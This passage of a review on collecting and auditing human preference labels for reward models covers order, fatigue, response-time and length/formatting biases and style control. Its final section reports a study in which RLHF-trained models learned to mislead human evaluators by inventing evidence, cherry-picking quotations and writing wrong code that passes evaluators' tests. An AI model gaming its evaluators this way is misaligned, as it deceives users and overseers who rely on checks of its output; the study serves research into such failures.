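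A fixed order causes more obvious trouble. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects this mistake in its first version, which tested a preference-predicting model on pairs where the preferred reply always came first. The model seemed to reach 95.2% accuracy, although its accuracy on training pairs in random order never passed 70%. It had learned to favour the first reply, and order contributed on average 1.5 times as much to its scores as content did. *PerSo* (2026), which tests judgments about persuasion, has a milder version of the problem in its human data. The correct answer came second in most of the items people saw, so those who chose it may have recognised the correct answer or simply favoured the second position.

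Finally, random order balances a dataset better than it balances any single pair. If the software flips a coin for each of three annotators, all three see the same order a quarter of the time. With a position effect as strong as Copilot Arena's, three people who see two equally good responses in the same order will all pick the first one 64% of the time, which looks like firm agreement about quality. A reward model trained on many thousands of pairs averages out most of these accidents, but they can mislead anyone who uses the labels of individual pairs as a test set or keeps only the pairs on which annotators agree. Using an even number of annotators and assigning half of them to each order fixes this. MultiPref's four annotators per pair would allow two in each.

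## Setting the pace and length of annotation sessions

An annotator usually judges many pairs in one sitting, and earlier pairs can influence later choices even when the two responses within each pair are shuffled. Hurry and fatigue can affect the choices too. Most of the evidence comes from other labelling tasks, such as rating translations or marking tweets as hateful. A few studies timed people as they compared AI responses or had them repeat a comparison, but none of these varied the order of the pairs, the time allowed or the length of the session. Applying findings from other tasks to preference labels is therefore mostly extrapolation.

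### The influence of earlier items

A sequence effect is a change in a judgment caused by the items judged just before it. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) looked for such effects in existing datasets by predicting each label from the correct answer and the same worker's previous label. If workers judged every item independently, the previous label would not improve the prediction.

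A worker's previous answer helped predict the next one, but the direction of the effect depended on the task. When workers decided which of two events happened first, they tended to switch answers. If a worker had a 50% chance of giving an answer after the opposite one, they would have only a 36% chance of giving it after the same one. Workers may have expected the answers to alternate (the gambler's fallacy), or the contrast with the last item may have changed how each one looked. On a 100-point scale for translation quality, scores moved slightly towards the previous score, perhaps because workers used it as an anchor. Among reliable workers, this effect shrank by about two thirds between the first and last thirds of a 100-item task.

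Even a small effect from the previous item can distort an item's label. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the difference to 0.12, because they all saw the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, so that the effect averages out across workers.

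Earlier responses may influence choices between two responses less than they influence ratings. If an excellent pair makes the next two responses look worse, both should suffer, and the choice between them should stay much the same. The excellent pair could still change how often annotators reject both responses, and it would affect separate ratings like those in HelpSteer2. This influence is harder to prevent within a conversation because the turns can't be shuffled. In HH-RLHF, for example, irritation with an early answer could carry over to later comparisons in the same conversation.

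Annotators also need time to learn what range of quality to expect. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) reports an experiment in which 240 people saw five circles one at a time and placed each in one of ten size bands relative to the whole set. The average scores of different circles were close together at first and spread out later, as people learned what sizes to expect. In a second experiment, two groups finished with the same five large circles. The group that had started with small circles rated them 8.99 out of 10 on average, while the group that had already seen the large ones rated them 6.78.

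Wang and Pananjady's correction assumes that a score reflects the item's rank among those seen so far. If r is that rank, counted from the smallest, and t is the item's position in the sequence, the expected score on a scale from 0 to 1 is

score = r / (t + 1)

Suppose the smallest of five circles comes first, then the three largest in increasing order, and finally the second-smallest. The first circle scores 1/2, since there is nothing to compare it with. The last ranks second of five and scores 2/6, which wrongly puts it below the first. To correct this, the method multiplies each score by t + 1, where t is the item's position in the sequence, rounds to the nearest possible rank, and inserts the item at that rank. For the last circle, 2/6 × 6 = 2, so it goes second from the bottom, above the first. Fifty people rated circles in this order. Twenty-five correctly remembered that the last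 circle was larger than the first, but 16 of them had still given it the lower score.

The correction often ranked items better than the raw scores did, both in simulations and on the circle data. But it needs ratings rather than choices, a record of the order in which items were rated, and people who judge each item relative to the others. Most annotation projects could more simply start everyone with practice items that cover the full range of quality, then discard the labels from those items.

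### Fatigue over a session or a project

For *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), 908 annotators each received a batch of 50 tweets to label. They were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the 50th tweet "hateful" than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it "offensive". These effects are small. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, splitting the two questions across two screens changed the rates by five to seven points. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom, but they can't separate it from the influence of earlier tweets because everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order.

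The fixed order also makes the result less certain than it looks. The published standard errors match a calculation that treats all 44,550 labels as independent, although about 15 people labelled each tweet, all at the same point in the order. If labels of the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors would be about 2.3 times as large. The decline in "offensive" labels would still be statistically significant, but the decline in "hateful" labels would not.

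*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger decline. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral, with two other options that they rarely used. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in a training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the annotators were labelling without much thought.

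But identical labels also follow one another by chance. For independent labels, the mean run length is

1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares)

About 15% of the tweets in the final dataset are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so runs of the same label would average 1.6 tweets by chance. The training batch had only 65 tweets, so its lower figure could easily be luck. In a batch of 500, an average of 1.9 is unlikely to be luck if the label shares stay the same. However, an annotator who came to call 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85 even without labeling on autopilot.

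The falling agreement may have other causes. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 where the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The later batches had longer gaps and overlapped with university deadlines, so distraction or slowly changing standards could have produced the decline. Speed doesn't seem to explain it. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. The decline happened over weeks, so it is poor evidence about how long one session should last.

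In contrast, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, found almost no change in signs of shortcuts as workers completed more items. They had 73 crowdworkers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages, and measured signs such as spending little time relative to the passage's length or copying its wording. Correlations between these measures and an item's place in the worker's sequence ranged from −0.09 to 0.02, so an item's place would explain less than 1% of the variation in any of them.

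Differences between workers seem to have mattered more. A model trained on questions from the third of workers who scored highest on the low-time measure answered 84.3% of the other workers' questions correctly, compared with 87.4% for a model trained on questions from randomly chosen workers. But workers were asked to write at most 32 questions each, which may be too few to tire anyone, and writing questions is more varied work than choosing between responses. Averaging the correlations could also hide a few workers who did tire.

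Practice may also hide fatigue. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites three studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. Time per item fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Steady quality could therefore mean either that annotators aren't getting tired or that practice is making up for their fatigue.

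### What a fast choice means

An annotator who chooses within a few seconds may have seen that one response was obviously better, or may have barely read either. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, then chooses. The drift, v, is how strongly the evidence favours one option, and the threshold, b, is how much evidence the person wants before choosing. A fast choice can therefore come from a high v or a low b.

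*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) explains how this connects to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of choosing the better response is the logistic function of 2bv, so 2bv is the gap between the two responses' scores. The mean decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv). Times in the table are in arbitrary units.

| Situation | Drift v | Threshold b | Mean time | Better response chosen |
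|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair, careful annotator | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Clear pair, careful annotator | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 95% |
| Close pair, hasty annotator | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 69% |

The last two rows have almost the same mean time, but their labels differ greatly in reliability. An auditor can tell the two situations apart by comparing times across annotators and pairs. A pair that everyone labels quickly is probably easy, while an annotator who is quick on every pair, including those that take others longer, is more likely to be rushing.

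When the threshold stays the same, faster choices indicate stronger preferences, and the label alone doesn't record that strength. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A with a drift of 1, and 40% prefer B with a drift of 2. With a threshold of 1, A wins about 54% of the choices, but the average preference favours B. Echenique and colleagues use response times to recover that average, even when each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. They tested the method on simulated data and on people's choices between sooner and later rewards, not on AI responses. They note that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, although doing so would cost very little.

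*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks choices by speed within a group, such as one annotator's labels, to avoid comparing fast annotators with slow ones. It then trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps between responses when the choice was faster. In simulations, it needed only 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The response times were simulated, however, and the paper's experiment with language models used agreement between annotators instead. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also uses decision times to learn from fewer choices.

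Long responses are also a problem because the basic drift-diffusion model leaves out reading time. Copilot Arena users typically chose within seconds. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds (about seven minutes) to compare two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. Because these times vary so much, a single minimum time for every task would make no sense.

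Discarding every quick choice would also be a mistake. *JudgmentBench* found that people identified deliberate differences in quality better by comparing outputs than by scoring them against written criteria. This advantage was similar across annotation times, though quick and slow comparisons may still have differed in accuracy.

Time pressure can also change what people base their judgments on. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds relied more on the rule's wording than those who had to answer within 4 seconds. If rushed annotators gave more weight to whatever is easiest to see in a response, their judgments would be systematically biased rather than just noisier. Testing this would require randomly assigning annotators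 different time limits for the same pairs. Wen and colleagues also limited people's time in their study of correctness judgments, but they compared models rather than time limits.

### The hypothesis that stress changes preferences

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained strain from stressful work could lead annotators to favour responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally. If annotators make 20% of their labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, they choose it 3 points more often overall. If that raises its share from 50% to 53%, the reward model learns to score it 0.12 higher than the alternative.

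The paper makes five predictions, of which only the first directly concerns annotators:

- Annotators prefer unconditional validation more strongly the longer they have worked with distressing content.
- The trained model's emotional style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts.
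- Affected models offer more validation relative to practical advice or referrals.
- On prompts where emotional support and safety rules pull in different directions, affected models offer support more often and refuse less.

Nobody has tested the hypothesis yet. The figures in the example are illustrative, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference ranking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three training stages of an open model, but it would only check whether their measures of emotional style work. Developers could also have chosen a warm style deliberately. The first prediction would be the most informative to test, but outsiders can't do so without companies' private records of what each annotator saw and chose. If labels stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would count against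 the hypothesis.

### Checks to build into a session

An auditor needs to know what each check would look like if annotators weren't getting tired.

| Check | Expected without fatigue | Possible sign of fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs repeated from an earlier day | Equally consistent early and late in the session | Less consistent late in the session |
| Runs of choices for the same side | As long as in shuffled labels | Longer than in shuffled labels, but only late in the session |
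| Time per word | Falls during practice, then levels off | Keeps falling while consistency also falls |
| Breaks at random times | No improvement after a break | More consistent choices after a break |

Using repeated comparisons to detect fatigue requires a baseline, because people are inconsistent even when they're fresh. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. An auditor who saw only that figure at the end of a long session might wrongly blame fatigue. A better test uses pairs that annotators judged on an earlier day, with half randomly assigned to the start of a new session and half to the end. Detecting a fall from 68% to 58% would take roughly 360 repeats in each half, so small projects will need to pool annotators.

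Annotators may forget their earlier scores even when they recognise the items. Two annotators in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) rated 250 texts again after four months. They recognised some but said they didn't remember how they had scored them. One thought a series of subjective texts had made the next ones seem more objective, which is another reason to vary what comes before each repeat.

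A consistency check may not detect a systematic change in judgment, because tired annotators who start picking the longer response may do so reliably. If each annotator sees the pairs in a separate random order, the early and late pairs should be similar on average. The auditor can then estimate how much weight annotators give to length early and late in the session. The two estimates should match if neither fatigue nor practice has changed what annotators reward.

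Run lengths should count consecutive choices of the same side of the screen. If each side wins half the time and the choices are independent, the mean run is 2. A constant position effect that gives one side 70% of choices raises the mean to 2.4, even without fatigue. Shuffling an annotator's own labels many times gives a fairer baseline than 2, because it keeps each side's share and removes only the order.

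Dividing the time spent on each pair by its number of words makes long and short pairs easier to compare. At 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word responses takes two and a half minutes, so an annotator who chooses after 20 seconds probably skimmed. The annotator may still have had a good reason, such as a disqualifying error in the first line. Reviewers should therefore check the annotator's other labels when the time per word is low, rather than automatically delete the label.

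Breaks are a useful test only if the software sets their timing, since annotators who choose their own may stop when they're tired or when the work gets difficult. None of these studies varied breaks or session length, so they don't support any particular limit. A developer could find a suitable limit by randomly assigning annotators to 30- or 60-minute sessions and comparing the labels from the final ten minutes.

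## Separating length and formatting from quality

In most preference datasets, annotators choose the longer response somewhat more often, and they tend to favour headings, bold type and lists. These preferences are usually slight, but a reward model can learn them, and training can then greatly amplify them. It is hard to say how much of this is a mistake, because longer answers often contain more of what the reader needs.

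### How closely choices follow length and markup

In HH-RLHF, chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones on average. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured means of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, with medians of 739 and 716. Their sample rows print the whole conversation, so both averages may include earlier turns that the two responses share. Shared text would leave the 16-character gap unchanged but make it proportionally smaller. The gap is 1.7% of 940 characters, but it would be 8% of a 200-character reply.

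The gaps are larger in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer2. It contains labels on 40,476 pairs, with specialist annotators for science, code and languages other than English. The table shows how much more of each feature the preferred responses had than the rejected ones, on average.

| Subset | Characters | List items | Bold markers | Headings |
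|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | +8.7% | +14% | +52% | +193% |
| Science and mathematics | +10.6% | +18% | +43% | +120% |
| Code | +19.4% | +32% | +65% | +120% |
| Multilingual | +3.6% | +7% | +77% | +263% |

The relative difference in headings is large mainly because headings are rare. Preferred responses in the general subset averaged 0.12 headings and rejected ones 0.04. Some of the length gap for code probably comes from NVIDIA's instructions, which told annotators to check whether code had enough comments. Comments make a response longer, so annotators may have preferred longer responses because they contained the comments NVIDIA asked for.

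People's priorities also change with the task. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) scored each feature by counting the pairs where the preferred response had more of it, subtracting the pairs where it had less, and dividing by the total. Length scored 0.257 for summaries of Reddit posts, so people preferred the longer summary in 63% of pairs. They preferred the longer response in 58% of pairs for answers to forum questions and 55% for answers based on documents. Other features mattered more than length. Matching the post's intent (0.596) and its formality (0.594) scored highest for summaries, and addressing the core question (0.362) scored highest for document-based answers.

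The language models in the same study favoured longer responses far more when they were writing. Oh and colleagues asked each model for five responses, deserving scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4o made the higher-scoring response longer in at least 96% of pairs on all three tasks. Asking for five levels of quality may encourage a model to add something at each level, although the models' ordinary responses were most similar to their top-scored ones. When GPT-4o judged existing responses, its length scores were 0.39, 0.07 and 0.05, much closer to the human scores.

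### How training enlarges a small preference

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the three English subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference and another on the multilingual subset. They used each to train the same policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. With the English reward model, the policy's average response on MT Bench grew from 1,828 characters to 6,920, and responses more than tripled in length on two other benchmarks. On one of those, Arena Hard, the average number of headings rose from 0.6 to 9.0. With the multilingual reward model, length changed by less than 5% on all three benchmarks, though headings on Arena Hard doubled to 1.3.

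Preferred responses in the English data were only 9–19% longer than rejected ones. But the reward model scored longer responses higher, and the policy could keep increasing its reward by producing responses far longer than any the annotators had compared. The two training runs also used different prompts, so the reward models may not explain the whole difference.

The benchmark RM-Bench directly tests how style affects reward models by pairing a correct response with an incorrect one and varying the style of each. When both were concise, the English reward model chose the correct one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the incorrect response was verbose, and to 54.9% when the verbose response also had markup. Under the same conditions, the multilingual reward model's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3% and then to 76.7%.

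GPT-4 Turbo, the judge for MT Bench, gave the policy trained with the English reward model 9.24, compared with 8.81 for the multilingual one and 8.29 before training. These scores don't establish that the longer responses were better, because an AI judge may score longer responses higher regardless of quality. One of the published examples is more informative. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of typing music as text, the policy trained with the English reward model added an introduction to the notation, an explanation of every line, a list of playback tools and some tips on composing.

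Wang and colleagues defend such answers by arguing that skipping a section is easier than asking a follow-up question. They add that many of the general annotators may have been beginners who would welcome the explanation. This defence is reasonable, but a beginner also can't tell which parts to ignore. The added explanation calls "A4" a whole note, but the tune's default length is an eighth note, so "A4" is a half note.

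### Style control

An auditor who only has the recorded choices can try to subtract style statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS then ran, added style to its Bradley-Terry regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The two β terms are the strengths of the models that wrote the responses. The z terms measure how the responses differ in length, headings, bold type and lists, and each γ is the weight on one of those differences. To compute a z, LMSYS divides the difference between the two responses' counts by the sum of those counts, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) give 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalises these values so that the weights are comparable. The fitted β terms rank the models as if their responses had been equal in style.

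Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If one normalised unit is one standard deviation, a response that is one unit longer than an equally strong model's response wins about 56% of the time. Leaving length out of the regression raised the weight on lists to 0.111, because responses with lists tend to be longer and the weight on lists then includes some of the effect of length.

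*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 update by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, gives similar weights of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type. It also adds tone, with weights from −0.043 for negative responses to 0.029 for very positive ones.

These weights are small, but they can change a model's rank a lot because many models have similar scores. In the 2024 analysis, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In the 2025 analysis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama-4-Maverick fell. The leaderboard's operators said Meta had customised that version to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

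The same weights don't suit every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 the site made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style control, the default for its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there. In May 2026 it extended the style-control method to two other biases in votes collected during ordinary chats, one towards the response on the left and the other towards models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns. Auditors can reuse the method because Arena publishes its ranking code, including an example of a style-controlled leaderboard.

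### When the correction removes quality too

Like any regression on recorded choices, style control can't fully separate length from quality when the two go together, as in the earlier example where correct answers happened to be longer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression doesn't measure the quality of the steps, so some of their value is counted as an effect of length.

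Suppose readers care only about content, not length. Two models write answers one unit longer than a third, plain model's. One fills the extra space with useful steps worth 0.5 points, and the other fills it with repetition worth nothing. Across the dataset, an extra unit of length brings useful content worth 0.25 points on average, so the regression gives length a weight of 0.25 and subtracts that much from both models' scores.

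| Model | What the extra length contains | True lead over the plain model | Lead after style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Useful steps | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Padded | Repetition | 0 | −0.25 |

The detailed model loses half the lead it deserves, and the padded model ranks below a plain model that readers consider just as good. Adding a measure of content to the regression, such as the number of correct and relevant facts, would reduce both errors.

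Longer answers do include some useful content that shorter ones leave out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what models omit when they are told that a user prefers short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cut its median answer from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median fell from 530 words to 152 and the share from 96% to 89%. Most of this loss came from the answers being shorter. But the figures are also evidence against treating length as quality, because Gemini removed more than four fifths of its words and still kept about four fifths of the critical items it would otherwise have included.

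Comparing only evenly matched models is another way to separate style from quality. Liu (2026), in *chatbot arena analysis*, predicted the winners of 98,000 Arena votes from 11 surface features of the responses. The predictions ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time (chance is 50%). Among models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, that figure fell to 58.5%, and the weight on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Paragraph structure and bullet points became relatively more important.

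Much of the raw length effect may therefore come from stronger models writing longer answers. Liu goes further, concluding that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models, but 58.5% is weak support for that conclusion. Two models that are equal on average can still give answers of unequal quality to a particular prompt, and the better answer may also have the better layout.

Matching models on win rate can also make a real length effect look smaller than it is. If readers reward length for its own sake, a wordy model can reach the same win rate as a terse one with less substance. In evenly matched pairs, the longer answers would then tend to be slightly worse, which would lower the estimated weight on length.

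### Changing the style and keeping the content

Experiments avoid these problems if they keep the content fixed. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, including length and list formatting. The model then rewrote each result to reverse the change, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted as the preference.

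Both people and preference models (reward models and AI judges) usually chose the structured version. The preference models chose it 89.5% of the time, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. If the 89.5% also holds for the reward models alone, most people preferred the structured version in at least about three quarters of pairs.

For length, by contrast, preference models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and their choices matched people's less well. Across all five features in the study, the exaggerated feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

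Bharadwaj and colleagues report an average disagreement of 39.4%, but some of that may be chance, because a majority of three votes is a noisy measure. If 60% of people would prefer one version, a majority of three randomly chosen people will still prefer the other 35% of the time. A perfect reward model would then seem to be wrong on about a third of such pairs.

The paired answers didn't always have the same content either. In the published example for length, the short answer states that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling and a 30-minute daily minimum, and turns stronger muscles into "muscular fortification". People may have preferred it for the extra facts or rejected it for the wording. The length and structure tests also used only single-sentence questions, which often need just a short answer.

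Bharadwaj and colleagues traced the reward models' preference for structure to their training data, where the structured response won 65.5% of the time when only one response had a list. They describe these labels as human choices, but the data come from the Skywork collection, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, combines labels from people and language models. The figure therefore doesn't measure human preferences alone.

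Asking a model for a longer answer changes even more than rewriting an existing answer does. In *JudgmentBench*, people chose the output designed to be better 66.9% of the time, but that output was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. To examine the effect of length, the researchers generated a new, long version of the weaker output and had the original annotators compare it with the same strong output. They acknowledge that this can't isolate a length bias. A model with more room may also write a better answer.

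Some reward models favour longer answers, while others favour shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took solutions to school mathematics problems and had a model rewrite them to be at least two to three times longer with the same final answer. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct one was verbose, but only 49.5% of the time when it was concise. The four newer reward models did better when the correct solution was concise. One from AllenAI preferred the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. Training against verbosity may have overcorrected these models, or short solutions may simply be more common among the good mathematics answers they learned from. Either way, an auditor should measure the direction of a reward model's length effect before correcting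 it.

### A shortcut or a wish for detail?

Length is easy to see, so annotators may use it as a shortcut for judging quality instead of reading carefully. Another explanation is that people often want detail and choose the response that has it. PRISM participants' comments support this second explanation. Chen and colleagues detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and requests for shorter ones from 7%. They also found praise of detail from 32% and praise of brevity from 12%.

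A wish for detail doesn't fully explain the weight people gave to length, though. People who asked for shorter answers gave length only slightly less weight. A typical increase in such requests lowered the weight by 0.78 rating points from the average of 5.56. If the weight came entirely from a conscious wish for detail, one might expect people who ask for brevity to differ more from the rest. But the comments only roughly measure what people want, and many participants left few of them, so the true difference could be larger.

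Medical answers provide a stronger argument that preferences can reward length that doesn't help. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred responses to clinical cases were systematically longer than rejected ones, and that models that did well in the comparisons tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. This held for both short and long cases. These results don't prove that length caused the choices, but the extra words evidently didn't make the responses safer.

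The two views predict different results in experiments that an auditor could run.

| Experiment | If length is a shortcut | If readers want detail |
|---|---|---|
| Add repetition to a correct answer | The longer version wins | The longer version ties or loses |
| Add relevant facts but keep the word count the same | Little or no gain | The version with more facts wins |
| Compare beginners with people who know the subject | Both give length similar weight | Beginners give it more weight |
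| Make annotators answer questions about both responses before choosing | The effect of length shrinks | The effect stays or grows |
| Have annotators use the response for a task | Longer responses win but don't help | People do better with the responses they prefer |

The first two experiments are most useful together, because both explanations can be true at once. Suppose repetition raises a response's share of choices from 50% to 53%, while new facts at the same length raise it to 65%. Most of the preference for long answers would then come from their content, and a correction should target only the three points from repetition. The results may differ between tasks, so the auditor should run both experiments separately for code, summaries, advice and simple factual questions.

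## Catching answers that are fluent, confident and wrong

Hu and colleagues' ranking of Reddit summaries didn't show whether annotators had forgiven a single invented fact or hadn't noticed it. Researchers who compared annotators' judgments with more careful ones found that people miss many factual errors, and probably miss more when an answer sounds confident.

### Errors in assertive answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first examines how much factual errors affect people's overall ratings. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A second group rated the quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. In a regression of the ratings on the error marks, refusals lowered the ratings most, while factual errors had a much smaller weight. People may not care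 much about facts, or the first group may have missed many factual errors. If they did, the regression would underestimate how much those errors matter.

An attention check gave some reason to doubt the marks. The researchers sometimes showed a response that a model had written for a different prompt, which made it irrelevant but no less factual. The instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the prompt, but crowdworkers still marked these responses more often for factual errors and self-contradiction. Their poor overall impression seems to have affected the specific judgments, much as people's feelings about the teacher did in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment.

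To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions. One was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple language or for complex, technical language. The models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully labelled 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error.

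| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers flagged cautious responses three times as often as assertive ones, although the researchers found only half as many errors in the cautious ones. Complex language had little effect on what the crowdworkers flagged.

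The researchers' percentages fit samples of about 50 to 60 responses per instruction (20.3% is 12 out of 59, for example). The rise from 20.3% to 24.6% is therefore about two responses, and could easily be chance. The contrast between assertive and cautious responses is better supported. Crowdworkers were below the researchers' count by 22 percentage points for assertive responses and 5 points for cautious ones. That 17-point difference has a 95% margin of error of roughly 15 points. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

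Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues report that including the refusals doesn't change their conclusions much, but excluding them may have left mostly questions that the models found easier. The remaining cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. So the experiment can't isolate the effect of tone. Still, a real difference in accuracy should have moved both groups' error counts in the same direction, but the crowdworkers' counts moved the opposite way.

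Assertive responses also got higher ratings for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68). Good responses may tend to sound assertive, annotators may rate responses higher for sounding assertive, or both. If annotators do reward the tone, training on their labels should make wrong answers more convincing.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by having people judge answers from the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Evaluators judged one answer at a time as right or wrong, rather than choosing between two responses as most annotators do.

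| | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Task for the model | Choose between two answers about a long passage and argue for the choice | Write a Python program for an algorithmic problem |
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Deepseek-Coder-7B |
| Evaluators | 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
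| Help available | The passage | A tool for running the program on their own tests |
| Pay per judgment | $3 if correct, $1.50 if not | $1 to $9, depending on correctness and stated confidence |

For question answering, the researchers trained one reward model on human judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they simulated one. It rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this simulated reward and evaluators' judgments was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63).

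Correctness barely changed after training, but evaluators approved more answers. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, rose sharply.

| Training reward | False positives before | False positives after | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
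| Two easiest program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

After the model was trained on the first of these rewards, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of its answers, which is worse than chance. They put in no less effort than before, using the full three minutes on passages both times and spending slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

Wen and colleagues read the answers and the evaluators' comments to find out what had changed. In question answering, the trained models:

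- invented evidence that looked relevant, including statistics, where the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsense
- picked out real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer
- argued consistently for one option, where the untrained model sometimes drifted into defending the other
- made subtler errors about cause and effect.

In programming, the trained model:

- wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of
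- used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made the code harder to read
- made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. The evaluator's first test showed that the untrained model's program was wrong, but the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, so the evaluator accepted it.

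### A dispute about the training set-up

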